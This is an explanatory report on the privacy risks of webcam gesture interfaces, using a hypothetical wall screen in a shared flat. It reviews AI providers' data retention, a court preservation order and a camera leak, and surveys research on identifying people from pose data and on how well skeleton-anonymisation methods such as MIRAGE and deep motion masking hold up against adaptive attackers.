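- **ChatGPT:** In 2025, OpenAI trained on personal users' conversations unless they opted out. It treated video from voice chats more cautiously, and used those clips for training only if the user chose to share them. It stored the clips for as long as the conversation stayed in the user's history, and for up to 30 days after the user deleted it.
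- **Claude:** In August 2025, Anthropic began asking personal users whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, and otherwise deletes them from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them.
- **Gemini:** In 2025, Google kept activity in the Gemini app for 18 months by default. It kept conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

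Someone who tries gesture control with a phone camera in one of these apps therefore gets different terms from someone who buys a finished product built on the same model.

Whatever the model provider promises, the wall screen's maker could still store every frame on its own server.

### A court order and a leak

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. According to OpenAI, the order applied to personal ChatGPT accounts and most developers, but not to business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025.

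The case concerned text, but a judge could issue a similar order for stored images. Deleting data after 30 days also differs in practice from never storing it. The order covered logs that were waiting to be deleted, but OpenAI had no logs to preserve for customers with zero retention.

Footage can also reach strangers through a software fault. On February 16, 2024, cameras made by Wyze, an American company that sells home security devices, came back online after an outage at its cloud provider. The sudden load caused recently added caching software to mix up cameras and accounts. Wyze reported that about 13,000 customers received small preview images from other people's cameras and that 1,504 of them tapped on the images. Tapping usually enlarged the picture and in some cases played a video.

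Wyze's own servers sent the images to the wrong accounts, so nobody had to break in, and encryption in transit would not have helped. Any service that stores pictures from many homes and shows them to customers could have a similar fault. A gesture interface has less reason to show people old footage, so its developer can avoid this risk by leaving that feature out.

### How much of this applies to gesture control

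These cases show what can happen to recordings but give little indication of how often it happens. The annotators naturally remembered the most disturbing clips, and neither Meta nor Sama has published what share of the reviewed material was intimate. Wyze said that more than 99.75% of its accounts were unaffected, but that figure covers only one fault at one company.

Wearers also carry glasses into bathrooms and bedrooms, while the wall screen stays in the living room. But the glasses usually send a picture when the wearer asks for something, whereas the wall screen sends one every second, whether or not anyone is gesturing. Over an evening it would upload far more pictures, most of them unrequested, and the residents could easily forget that it was running.

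Makers of gesture interfaces have the same motive for human review. In its terms for voice recordings, Meta gives the example of a reviewer who checks whether the glasses played the next song when the wearer asked for it. The wall screen's maker would be just as interested in failed attempts to skip a song. But to check a hand gesture, the reviewer would have to look at video frames instead of listening to a recording, and those frames would also show the friend on the sofa.

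Meta keeps most of the sensor data from its own gesture products on the device. In its privacy policy effective October 2025, Meta (2025) says that its virtual reality headsets process raw images of the user's hands and body on the headset, and that hand tracking works from "abstracted hand and body data". Meta does collect measurements such as tracking quality and the number of gestures a user makes. It also sells a wristband that detects gestures from the electrical activity of the muscles, without a camera.

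Even so, some sensor data reaches Meta when something goes wrong. A headset's crash log can contain very small fragments from any camera in use at the time. When a wristband's owner reports a bug, the report includes sensor data, which Meta links to the owner's account and stores until the owner deletes it, according to Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026).

A wall screen that uploaded only pose data would face the same problem with repairs. If the software mistook a sweep for a raised palm, an engineer could find the error from the wrist coordinates without seeing the room. But if the pose estimator had misplaced the wrist, the coordinates would not show why, and the engineer would want the original frame.

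## Experiments on identifying people from pose data

Keypoints differ from person to person because people have different body proportions and move differently. If the wall screen uploaded only pose data, its maker could use either difference to work out which of the four flatmates had skipped a song.

### Body proportions and movement style

A program measures body proportions by dividing the distance between two keypoints, such as the shoulder and elbow, by another such distance, so the result does not depend on how far away the person is. In the invented figures for the resident's sweep, the upper arm was about 1.06 times as long as the forearm. A single frame gives only a rough ratio, because the pose estimator misplaces joints slightly and an arm pointing towards the camera looks short. Over hundreds of frames, the random errors largely cancel out.

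Measuring movement style requires a sequence of frames. A program calculates each joint's speed from the change in its position, and its acceleration from the change in its speed. It can then summarise how fast the wrist usually moves, how much its speed varies, and whether the head moves along with the arm. These measurements would differ between two flatmates with equally long arms if one sweeps from the shoulder and the other from the elbow. According to *Decoding identity from motion*, each person in theory has a motor signature that stays largely stable over time and differs from other people's.

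Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, removed one kind of cue at a time from recordings of 57 people walking. Infrared cameras had tracked 62 markers on each person's body over 20 strides. The researchers trained a program on three-quarters of the strides and tested it on the rest. The program identified the right person 91% of the time from only the walker's average pose, which contains no movement, and 94% of the time from only the first pose of each stride. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

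The program was just as accurate when it used only movement, the changes from one pose to the next. The legs alone gave 100% accuracy, and removing them lowered it only to 97%. The head alone gave the lowest accuracy, under 60%, and the torso and the hips did only slightly better. Because the cues largely duplicate one another, a developer who removes one still uploads the identifying information in the rest.

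These tests do not fully separate build from movement, because someone with long legs also takes longer strides. Bigand, Prigent and colleagues (2021) separated the two more thoroughly in *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature of the Identity*. They tracked the upper bodies of six deaf people describing pictures in French Sign Language, and made the signers' data more alike in three steps.

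| Data given to the program | Five-second clips matched to the right signer |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.1% |
| Everyone scaled to the same size | 95.1% |
| Everyone also given the same limb lengths | 93.8% |
| Everyone also given the same average posture | 86.8% |

Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The researchers tested only six people and tuned one of the program's settings to give the highest accuracy on the test clips, which inflates the results. Signing also involves far more movement than a gesture for skipping a song. Even so, the program could recognise the signer in most clips after every signer had been given the same skeleton, so uploading everyone's gestures on a standard skeleton would not make them anonymous.

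### Forty people and several cameras

Much of the research on pose data uses NTU RGB+D 60, a set of recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions in front of Microsoft's Kinect, a depth-sensing camera that estimates the 3D positions of 25 joints. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained a program to identify the person from joint coordinates alone and tested it on recordings from a different camera. Its top prediction was correct about 80% of the time, and the correct person was among its top five predictions 97% of the time. Random guessing would score 2.5% and 12.5%.

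In *MIRAGE*, Carr and colleagues ran four other identification models on the same collection, unaltered, before testing their anonymiser. The models scored 75.9%, 75.4%, 72.8% and 54.6%. The highest and lowest scores both came from models designed to recognise people by their gait. Testing only the weakest model would have underestimated the risk by more than 20 percentage points.

Both experiments show that people can still be identified when the camera changes. They provide less evidence about identification on a different day, because splitting the recordings by camera does not ensure that the training and test clips come from different days, or even different performances.

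### 55,541 virtual-reality players

The largest experiment included recordings from different days, but it used virtual-reality headsets instead of cameras facing the body. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) obtained about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. Each recording gives the position and angle of the player's head and hands at least 60 times a second.

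The researchers trained their program on five minutes of movement per player and tested it on separate sessions, almost always from other days. With 100 seconds of movement, it identified the right player among all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases. Accuracy fell to 73.20% with ten seconds and 48.45% with two seconds.

For every block, the program summarised the second before the cut and the second after it with figures such as the highest, lowest and average position of each hand. It also used details of the block and the cut, so that it could compare how different players responded to the same thing. The eight most useful measurements reflected the player's height and reach, but overall, body measurements supplied only 22.9% of the information the model used to tell players apart, and movement supplied 73.9%. Nair and colleagues argue that height and arm length would be enough to distinguish tens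 or even hundreds of people, but that distinguishing as many players as this study included also requires movement.

The program identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, but had much more difficulty identifying those with five or fewer. It learned from the same amount of data for each player, so more training data does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that practice makes people's movements more consistent. The same might happen to residents who skip songs with the same sweep every evening.

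The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate for the wall screen. Beat Saber players make large, fast movements in response to similar prompts, and their headsets measure position more precisely than a webcam can. Nair and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to other kinds of virtual-reality software. A gesture interface might record only a few seconds of deliberate movement in an evening, unless it also uploads the poses of people sitting on the sofa.

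### How much information a household takes

Singling out one person among N equally likely people takes log₂(N) bits of information, because each bit halves the number of candidates.

| Group | People (N) | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| The four flatmates | 4 | 2.0 |
| The flatmates and four regular guests | 8 | 3.0 |
| The Kinect collection | 40 | 5.3 |
| The walking study | 57 | 5.8 |
| The Beat Saber players | 55,541 | 15.8 |

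Identifying someone within a household takes so few bits because the company already knows which home the data came from. If the 55,541 people were all customers of the wall screen's maker, the account or device number would narrow them to four flatmates and supply about 13.8 of the 15.8 bits. The pose data would have to supply only the other two. One reliable difference, such as forearm length, could split the flatmates into two pairs, and a second, such as handedness, could distinguish the two people in each pair.

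Telling four flatmates apart takes at least two bits, and that minimum assumes clean measurements. Two siblings of the same build might have arm ratios that differ by less than the estimator's error, and the program would then need more frames or other cues. But Nair and colleagues estimate that their eight measurements of height and reach alone provide about 12 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 4,000 people. Image coordinates would provide fewer because they give proportions instead of actual sizes, but the flatmates would become hard to tell apart only if most of those 12 bits were lost.

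### Hands and signing

Guests add a different problem because the program has to detect when someone is not one of the four residents. Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, using data from a hand-tracking sensor. Their dataset covers 21 people holding 17 fixed hand poses, so it contains hand shapes but no moving gestures. Their program used the sensor's measurements, including joint positions and finger widths, along with the distance from the palm to each fingertip and the angles between fingers.

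The researchers trained the program on 20 of the people and treated the remaining one as a stranger, repeating the test until everyone had been the stranger once. The best program named the 20 known people correctly 99.49% of the time, but that figure is inflated because they tested it on the complete dataset, including the samples it had learned from. Accuracy was 91.29% when the stranger's samples were included. The program mistook the stranger for one of the known people in about 15% of the stranger's samples. A wall screen with that error rate would sometimes record the visiting friend's gestures under a resident's name.

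Hand movements can also identify people. Hamza, Hamid and Akram (2025), in *Person Identification from Egocentric Human-Object Interactions using 3D Hand Pose*, identified 12 people from 21 joints per hand as they handled objects such as a notebook. They combined finger lengths and joint angles with the speed, acceleration and rhythm of the movement. The program's F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missed identifications, was 97.52%. The score would probably be lower in everyday use, because some of the clips overlapped in time and near-identical frames may have appeared in both training and testing. Three of the 12 people also came from a separate collection, so the program may have recognised differences between the collections instead of between hands.

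The data most like the wall screen's comes from a sign language experiment, which used keypoints from ordinary video. In *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024) took a network trained to recognise Turkish signs from estimated poses and retrained only its last layer to identify the signer. It was right 80.18% of the time, compared with 3.23% for guessing. The earlier layers had been trained only to recognise signs, but their output contained enough information to identify the signer in most cases. A gesture recogniser on a company's server could retain identifying information in the same way, even if nobody designed it to.

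The researchers then replaced each signer's body and face proportions with average ones and left the hands unchanged. A program trained on the altered data still identified 65.34% of signers. The remaining identifying information could have come from the hands, the movements or both.

People can identify some signers by eye from their movements. Deaf viewers in *Person Identification Based on Sign Language Motion* watched moving dots and identified signers they knew. Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Person Identification from Pose Estimates in Sign Language*, showed skeletons to users of Swiss German Sign Language and concluded that pose estimates do not reliably make signers anonymous. A friend or relative may therefore be able to recognise someone from a stick figure. An earlier paper, *Natural hand gestures for human identification in a Human-Computer Interface* (2011), found that gestures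 used to control a computer were "highly discriminative" and proposed using them to personalise interfaces.

### Other days and other devices

Experiments that record each person on a single day can overstate how well movement identifies people. Nair and colleagues cite a 2019 laboratory experiment by Pfeuffer and others in which 22 people pointed, grabbed, walked and typed in virtual reality over two sessions. The program identified at most 40% of them. A larger experiment by Miller and others identified 95% of 511 people, but it recorded all of each person's sessions on the same day. Nair and colleagues' result shows that movement can identify people across days when there is enough of it and the task stays the same, but a few casual gestures may not be enough.

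Tracking quality also affects how easily people can be identified. Beat Saber players who used Windows Mixed Reality headsets were harder to identify than average, and those who used the Valve Index, which tracks more precisely, were easier. Better pose estimators would probably make users of the wall screen easier to identify too, since placing the wrist more accurately improves the record of both the gesture and the person making it.

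None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on one pose estimator's output could identify the same people in another's. Estimators differ in where they place a hip or a shoulder, which would change the measured proportions. This would hinder a company trying to find a resident of the flat in a gym's pose data, but not the wall screen's maker, which uses the same estimator every evening.

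### Attackers without named recordings

Nearly all these tests assume that attackers already have labelled recordings of the people they want to identify. A stranger who intercepts one evening of keypoints from the flat has no such recordings, and could learn only that several people use the screen. But if each flatmate sets up a named profile for the calendar, the maker can label the pose data recorded while that profile is open with the flatmate's name.

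In *Linkage Attack on Skeleton-based Motion Visualization*, Carr, Lu and Xu (2023) built a program to judge whether two clips of joint positions show the same person. They trained it on clips of 40 people and tested it on clips of 66 others. An attacker would need only one reference clip of the target, and the researchers point out that anyone can extract skeletons from public videos.

Half the pairs showed the same person. The program recognised 81.4% of these, and 68.3% of the matches it reported were correct. Its F1 score was 0.743, not much higher than the 0.667 it would have scored by answering "same person" every time. The published rates imply that it was right on about 72% of all pairs and wrongly matched about 38% of the pairs that showed different people. In Carr and colleagues' later tests, a linkage program of the same design was right on about 67% of pairs.

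Such a program would be poor at finding someone in a crowd. Suppose a gym has pose data on 500 members, one of whom is the resident. Comparing one clip of the resident with one clip of each member would probably flag the resident, but also about 190 other people, which narrows the search by only about 1.4 bits. Comparing many clips per person might do better, although the program could repeat the same mistake across clips of the same two people. Within the flat, the account has already ruled out most people, so a gain of 1.4 bits would help much more.

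### Sex, age, health and emotion

To infer an attribute such as sex, an attacker can train a program on recordings of other people. Moon and colleagues trained a program to predict gender from joint coordinates, and it was right 87% of the time on people it had not seen before. Hanisch and colleagues also tested on new people in their walking study. Reducing each stride to a single average pose barely affected recognition of sex, but removing the body's fixed shape did affect it, so build seems to matter more than movement. A single uploaded frame of keypoints might therefore reveal a person's sex.

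The evidence on age is more limited. Nair and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that distinguished children's movements from adults' with 66% accuracy, but it had only eight participants. A home camera system may not need movement style to tell a child from an adult, since height in metres would often be enough.

Clinicians use gait to help diagnose conditions such as stroke and Parkinson's disease, as Hanisch and colleagues note. Movement therefore contains medical information, but a webcam's keypoints may not be precise enough to reveal it, and none of the experiments here measured how often they would. Some health problems could be detected without a trained model. For example, if a resident hurt a shoulder, the coordinates would show that the wrist no longer rose above it.

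Emotion is harder still to assess. *Rethinking the Role of Feature Engineering and Learning Strategies* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to infer hidden emotions from silent videos of interviews with tennis players. The entry was 76.9% accurate. The contest labelled the players' emotions according to the result of the match, so the programs were in effect guessing who had won. The winning entry combined body, face and hand keypoints with features from the video itself and written descriptions by Google's Gemini, so its score does not show what pose data alone would reveal. The researchers also adjusted a cut-off using feedback from the contest's leaderboard, which may have raised the score.

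### Calling pose data private

Developers have often described pose data as private without testing the claim. In *Evaluating the Immediate Applicability of Pose Estimation for Sign Language Recognition* (2021), Moryossef, Tsochantaridis and colleagues called skeleton poses "person-independent, privacy-preserving" representations. In a test three years later, Moryossef identified four out of five signers from skeleton poses.

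Baldassini, Pistolesi and Lazzerini (2025) argue in *Don’t call it privacy-preserving or human-centric pose estimation* that researchers judge pose systems almost entirely by accuracy and do not define privacy in a measurable way. Sending and storing the data adds risks that accuracy scores do not measure. In their view, developers who have not measured privacy have no grounds for claiming that their systems protect it. They also reject the assumption that switching from colour video to another kind of data guarantees privacy.

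The proposed assessment scores how sensitive the input data is and applies a penalty that grows with each risky processing step, including two points for using the cloud. It also labels whether the system complies with data protection law and includes a re-identification test, which uses trained models to check whether the output still reveals who someone is. A wall screen that sent keypoints to a hosted model would receive the cloud penalty even though no video left the flat.

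The re-identification test is the most useful part of this proposal, but its result would depend heavily on how the developer ran it. Four models gave scores from 54.6% to 75.9% on the same 40 people. A developer could also get a reassuring score by testing a large crowd with short clips, even if the product is sold to households of four. A meaningful test for the wall screen would record small groups on one day, try to identify them on another, and include guests.

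Sending only pose data greatly reduces exposure even if people can still be identified from it, which is a good reply to Baldassini and colleagues. Pose data doesn't show bank statements, naked bodies or faces that a contractor might recognise. Matching strangers also becomes much harder. The dedicated face recognition program tested by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel was right on 97.31% of pairs of photos, compared with about 72% of pairs for the skeleton linkage program. The two tests used different people and recordings, but the gap is wide. Named photos of faces are also far easier to find than named recordings of someone's movements.

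Baldassini and colleagues accept part of this. They say pose data hides physical appearance, and they consider a system that processes and obscures data locally, without storing or sending it, less risky than one that keeps colour video in the cloud. The disagreement is mainly about what a company may promise. The wall screen's maker could truthfully say that no picture of the living room leaves the device, but it could not call the uploaded data anonymous on that basis, whatever the law counts as identifiable, because two bits of information are enough to tell the flatmates apart.

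## Tests of methods that anonymise pose data

The wall screen's maker could try to remove the identifying details before uploading anything. An anonymiser on the device would alter each set of keypoints so that a sweep is still recognisable as a sweep, but not as a particular resident's. Researchers have tried adding random noise, adding a learned correction to each frame, moving the motion onto another body, and basing the correction on earlier frames. Several of these methods look effective against a passive attacker, who has trained an identification model only on unaltered data. But they either protect people much less against an adaptive attacker, who trains on the anonymiser's output, or make the actions hard to recognise.

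### Random noise

The simplest anonymiser adds a random number to every coordinate in every frame. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* tested this on a Kinect dataset of 40 people. With unaltered data, a network identified the action correctly 95.1% of the time and the person 81.0% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, in the dataset's coordinate units, lowered those figures to 44.3% and 32.4%. Noise of 0.02 lowered them to 12.7% and 10.2%. With that much noise, the wall screen would misread most gestures, and an attacker would still identify people four times as often as by guessing.

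Both networks had trained on clean data. Training on noisy data would probably help both a gesture recogniser and an attacker. An attacker can also reduce independent random errors by averaging over many frames. If a resident sits still for ten seconds in front of a camera that records 30 frames a second, averaging the 300 positions of each joint shrinks a typical error of 5 cm to about 3 mm, which would be precise enough to compare shoulder widths. A sweep lasts less than a second, so the gesture recogniser has far fewer frames to average.

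### A learned correction to each frame

Moon and colleagues replaced the random numbers with a correction that a network learns through adversarial training. In this kind of training, an anonymiser and an identity classifier improve by working against each other:

1. The anonymiser alters a batch of recordings.
2. An action classifier, trained beforehand and then left unchanged, tries to name each action, while the identity classifier tries to name each person.
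3. The training program adjusts the anonymiser to make the actions easier to recognise and the identity classifier less certain, while keeping the joints close to their original positions.
4. The identity classifier trains on the altered recordings, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, the anonymiser minimises this sum:

action error − a × H + b × ‖x − f(x)‖²

Here x is the original recording, f(x) is the altered one, and H is the entropy of the identity classifier's output, a measure of its uncertainty. The weights a and b set the relative importance of privacy and closeness to the original recording.

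The anonymiser is designed to make a classifier uncertain, because a classifier that is reliably wrong still reveals information. If a classifier always got a person's sex wrong, an attacker could reverse each answer to get the right one. This happened to a lesser degree in one of the researchers' tests, where a classifier named the right sex only 42.2% of the time, so an attacker who reversed its answers would have been right 57.8% of the time.

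The simpler of the two anonymisers processes each frame separately. It can change the apparent length of an arm but has no record of how fast the arm is moving. On the 40-person collection, it lowered re-identification accuracy from 81.0% to 4.2%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. Action recognition accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 91.8%.

However, the identity classifier behind the 4.2% had trained on unaltered recordings, so it was a passive attacker. That matters because, in another of the researchers' experiments, small changes designed to fool one identification network cut that network's accuracy to zero, but a network they did not target still identified 36.2% of the recordings.

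In *MIRAGE*, Carr and colleagues retrained the per-frame anonymiser and tested it against both kinds of attacker. The passive attacker identified 44.3% of clips and the adaptive one 69.4%, compared with 75.4% for unaltered data. They used different classifiers from the original and halved one of the weights, which may explain why even their passive attacker did so much better than 4.2%. The two attackers used the same type of network on the same anonymiser's output and differed only in their training data, which explains the rise from 44.3% to 69.4%.

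### Moving the motion onto another body

Motion retargeting comes from animation, where it transfers an actor's movements to a character with a different build. Carr, Xu and Lu (2024) adapted it for privacy in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*. Their program uses two encoders, networks that compress a clip into a set of numbers. One is meant to capture the action, and the other the person's build, manner of moving and other individual traits. A decoder then rebuilds a clip from both sets. To anonymise the resident's sweep, the program keeps the numbers for the action, replaces the resident's other set with another person's, and decodes the combination.

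The program learns to do this from pairs of people who performed the same two actions in front of the same camera, so it can compare its output with a real recording of the second person performing the first person's action. The researchers also added adversarial training, in which an identity classifier predicts who the person is from the numbers that represent the action, and the encoder learns to leave out anything that would help identify them.

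An identification network correctly identified people in 85.0% of the original clips. Ordinary retargeting onto one fixed body reduced this to 19.3%, and combining retargeting with adversarial training reduced it to 6.5%. The network was again a passive attacker. The researchers judged usefulness by the distance between joint positions and did not test whether a program could still recognise the actions.

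The later tests in *MIRAGE* were less favourable. Action classifiers trained on unaltered data recognised 2.4% of actions in the adversarial version's output, compared with the 2.0% expected from guessing. Retraining the classifiers on that output raised this to only 19.9%, while an attacker who retrained identified the person in 24.2% of clips. A small average error in joint positions evidently does not guarantee that actions remain recognisable.

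Retargeting also does not suit live gesture control. The 2024 program works on clips of 75 frames (2.5 seconds), cutting longer clips and padding shorter ones by repeating the last frame. Its encoders need the whole clip before the decoder can produce the first altered frame. A sweep takes about 0.6 seconds, but the resident would have to wait for the clip to end before the song skipped. Shorter clips would reduce the delay but give the encoders less movement to work from. The delay would not matter to a clinic that anonymises stored recordings.

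A live anonymiser has to be causal, meaning each output frame depends only on the current and earlier frames. Retargeting also needs a second body, but that is a smaller obstacle because the maker could ship one standard body with every screen.

### MIRAGE

Carr and colleagues designed MIRAGE to be causal and to need no second body. For each incoming frame s, it releases

s + βδ

where δ is a learned correction to each of the 75 coordinates (25 joints in three dimensions) and β sets its strength, up to 1. Suppose the resident's wrist is 0.40 metres to one side of the camera's centre line and the correction for that coordinate is 0.15 metres. At full strength, MIRAGE would report 0.55 metres. At a strength of 0.3, it would report 0.445.

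MIRAGE calculates the correction δ with attention, a method that weights earlier frames by their relevance to the current one. The correction can therefore depend on the speed and rhythm of a movement, which a per-frame anonymiser cannot use. Adversarial training shapes the correction here too, with identity classifiers applied to both the network's internal values and its output. Another network is trained to distinguish altered recordings from real ones, which pushes the output towards natural-looking data.

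The researchers ran all 56,578 recordings through MIRAGE both as whole clips and frame by frame. The results differed by at most about 0.007 mm, so the scores below apply to a live system's output.

The version behind the main results keeps every past frame in memory, which is impractical for a screen that runs all evening. After 10,000 frames, or about five and a half minutes at 30 frames a second, it used 334 megabytes of memory and took 16 milliseconds per frame. A version limited to 64 stored frames ran through 100,000 frames without slowing down. An adaptive attacker identified 43.6% of its clips, against 41.9% for the unlimited version from the same training run. With only four stored frames, the attacker identified 48.6%. These timings come from server graphics cards, so they do not show whether the processor in a wall screen could keep up.

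### Results when both sides retrain

Carr and colleagues ran the same test on several methods, using recordings of 49 actions that people perform alone from the 40-person collection. For each method, they trained a new action classifier on the altered recordings, as a company that adopted the anonymiser would, and a new identification model, as an adaptive attacker would. Random guessing would get the action right 2.0% of the time and the person right 2.5% of the time. DisentangledTMR is the group's newest retargeting method.

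| Data released | Actions recognised | People re-identified | Can run live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pose data | 89.1% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Per-frame correction (Moon and colleagues) | 88.7% | 69.4% | Yes |
| MIRAGE | 83.9% | 43.4% | Yes |
| DisentangledTMR | 55.4% | 12.2% | No |

The per-frame correction loses almost no accuracy but provides little protection. DisentangledTMR hides people best, but nearly half the actions in its output go unrecognised. MIRAGE falls between them, lowering re-identification by 32 percentage points and action recognition by about five. The share of misread actions rises from 10.9% to 16.1%, and a resident would notice a screen that makes about 50% more mistakes.

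The comparison does not establish why MIRAGE is more private than the per-frame correction. MIRAGE uses earlier frames, but it also moves each joint further, by 21 cm on average compared with 9 cm, and is trained towards different goals. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate these possible causes. They also developed three of the methods they compared and adapted the per-frame one, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

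An interface has to tolerate shifts of 21 cm. A recogniser that only has to distinguish a sweep from a raised palm can learn to allow for them, but if a resident moved a cursor by pointing at the screen, the cursor would appear in the wrong place. The Kinect data has almost no finger detail, so the test also doesn't show how well a recogniser would detect a pinch.

### Why tests with unaltered training data mislead

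The results are very different for models trained only on unaltered recordings, which identify just 10.36% of people in the same output from MIRAGE but also recognise only 37.04% of actions. With DisentangledTMR, they identify 22.09% of people and recognise 75.82% of actions. MIRAGE's results were similar across ten types of network, which on average identified 9.2% of people and recognised 40.7% of actions.

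MIRAGE moves every joint by about 20 cm, so a network trained on ordinary skeletons often misclassifies the action. But MIRAGE always turns the same input into the same output, and its shifts are regular enough for a new network to learn. Retraining therefore raises action recognition from 37% back up to 83.9%, but it also raises re-identification from about 10% to 43.4%. The 10% figure mostly reflects how unfamiliar the altered data is to a network that has not been retrained. A developer who advertised it as the system's privacy would, to be consistent, have to advertise 37% as its accuracy.

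Weakening the correction does not solve the problem. At a strength of 0.3, classifiers trained on unaltered data recognise 77.7% of actions, but an adaptive attacker identifies the person in 59.6% of clips. Changing the training involves the same trade-off between recognising actions and hiding identity. When the researchers removed the identity classifier that examines the output, action recognition by an existing classifier rose from 29.7% to 56.0% in that training run, but adaptive re-identification also rose, from 41.9% to 57.9%.

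The maker could retrain its own gesture recogniser on altered data. It would have less control over a general-purpose hosted model, which was presumably not trained on MIRAGE's output and might perform as badly on it as the existing classifiers did. Carr and colleagues did not test such models.

Besides MIRAGE, a 2024 study by Hanisch and others, cited by Carr and colleagues, supports testing with adaptive attackers. It found that tests of face and gait anonymisers often assume an attacker who knows nothing about the anonymiser, and so overstate the protection. That assumption is especially weak for the wall screen, because its maker wrote the anonymiser. If the flatmates use named profiles, the maker doesn't need unaltered recordings of them, because the altered ones arrive with names attached.

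### People who remain identifiable

Carr and colleagues trained six adaptive attackers against MIRAGE. The strongest identified 49.3% of clips, which is higher than the 43.4% in the table and nearly 20 times the rate of guessing. The weakest, a network designed to recognise gait, identified 25.7%. None of the six tried to use MIRAGE's published settings to reconstruct the original coordinates, so an attacker that did might identify more clips.

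Protection also varied between collections. Among 106 people in a larger Kinect collection, an adaptive attacker identified the person in 36.5% of altered clips and 67.6% of unaltered ones. Among 100 people in a Korean collection, half of them elderly, the attacker identified the person in 17.8% of altered clips and 45.6% of unaltered ones.

Individuals differed widely from these averages. Carr and colleagues give figures for each person only for passive attackers. One passive attacker identified the person in 8.7% of clips, but its success rate was 0.7% for the median person and 41.2% for the most exposed. For seven of the twelve passive attackers, the same two people were the easiest to identify. Something distinctive about those two evidently remains after the correction, so a flatmate with an unusual build or way of moving might get little benefit from an anonymiser that works well for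 the other flatmates.

An attacker can also combine several clips. Suppose a program names the right person in 43.4% of clips, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 39 people. It looks at five clips of one resident and picks the name that comes up most often. The right name wins outright in two situations:

- It comes up at least three times, which has a probability of 37.8%.
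- It comes up exactly twice and the three wrong names all differ, which has a probability of 31.6%.

These add up to 69.3%. Settling ties at random would raise the total to 74.4%. With the strongest attacker's accuracy of 49.3% per clip, the right name would win outright 78% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, because every clip of a resident shows the same body. If the altered skeleton resembles a flatmate's in one clip, it probably will in the next. In the extreme case, a program would always recognise 43.4% of people and never the rest, so extra clips would not help. The uneven results suggest that the real benefit of extra clips lies between that case and the calculation above. However, a vote ignores how confident the program was about each clip, so a better way of combining them might recognise more people.

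Experiments on unaltered data show that combining recordings of a person can make identification much more accurate. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, tested an older identification model on 500 Beat Saber players. It identified the right player in 56.6% of individual recordings. When the researchers scored it by player, using 50 test recordings each, it correctly identified 97.6% of the players. A wall screen that uploads altered gestures every evening would soon supply dozens of clips of each resident.

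### A new disguise for each session

Nair and colleagues designed deep motion masking to prevent this kind of accumulation. MIRAGE disguises a person the same way every time, but deep motion masking draws 32 random numbers at the start of each session and uses them to choose a false identity. The player keeps that identity for the whole session and gets another one in the next.

The researchers first trained one network to classify whether two recordings show the same action and another to classify whether they show the same player. They then trained the anonymiser to change a recording so that the first network still classified the action as the same but the second classified the player as different. A final network smooths out the jitter this introduces. The process uses only current and past data and adds less than a millisecond of delay.

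The researchers tested it on 1,000 players. Their best identification model recognised 96.5% of them from unaltered data. With masking, the three models they tried identified between 0.1% and 3.7%, even when trained on masked recordings. These results are far better than MIRAGE's, but the attackers had a harder task. Each model trained on a single masked session per player, so it learned one false identity for each player and then had to recognise the same player under a different one. The researchers did not train any model on many masked sessions from the same person, because they assumed that nothing else, such as an internet address, would link those sessions.

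That assumption would not hold for the wall screen. Its sessions all come from one account, and named profiles would divide them by resident. The maker could collect hundreds of anonymised recordings of each resident and train a model to find what they have in common. An outsider with the anonymiser and a few named recordings could generate as many anonymised versions as needed to train such a model. Nobody has published a test of deep motion masking against either attacker, so its low scores do not show that it would protect a household.

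The best identification model did worse after training on masked data, with its accuracy falling from 3.7% to 0.1%. Nair and colleagues think this happened because the anonymiser had trained against a network of the same design, which made it particularly effective against that design. It might be less effective against an attacker's model with a different design, so this result also calls for caution.

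Masking changed the distance between a player's cut and the centre of the block by 6.5 cm on average, but the final score by only 0.7%. A 6.5 cm change would be tolerable for a sweeping gesture but not for a pinch. The researchers trained the system only on head and hand movements from one game, so a version for camera keypoints would need new training data.

### Regenerated motion and shuffled landmarks

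*Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026) takes another approach to full-body motion, recreating it with foundation motion models, which have already learned how human bodies normally move. The aim is an altered recording that still looks natural, which matters more for a virtual-world avatar than for a command to skip a song. Carr and colleagues report that Pantomime reduces identification accuracy to 10%, but they did not include it in their common test, so this figure cannot be compared with MIRAGE's 43.4%.

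The method closest to the wall screen's purpose is a 2024 system by Ignasiak and others that recognises hand signs from a webcam with a network trained in the cloud. According to *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition* (Heya and Arefin, 2026), the user's device extracts the hand landmarks, permutes them, and sends only the result. The system assumes an "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, one that does its job properly but may try to learn what it can from the data. Heya and Arefin's own system computes on encrypted sensor readings, so the provider sees no readable data.

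Permuting landmarks changes their order but not their values. If the new order stays fixed, a network can learn to recognise gestures from the permuted data, which makes the method useful. But a network could also learn to recognise people from the same data.

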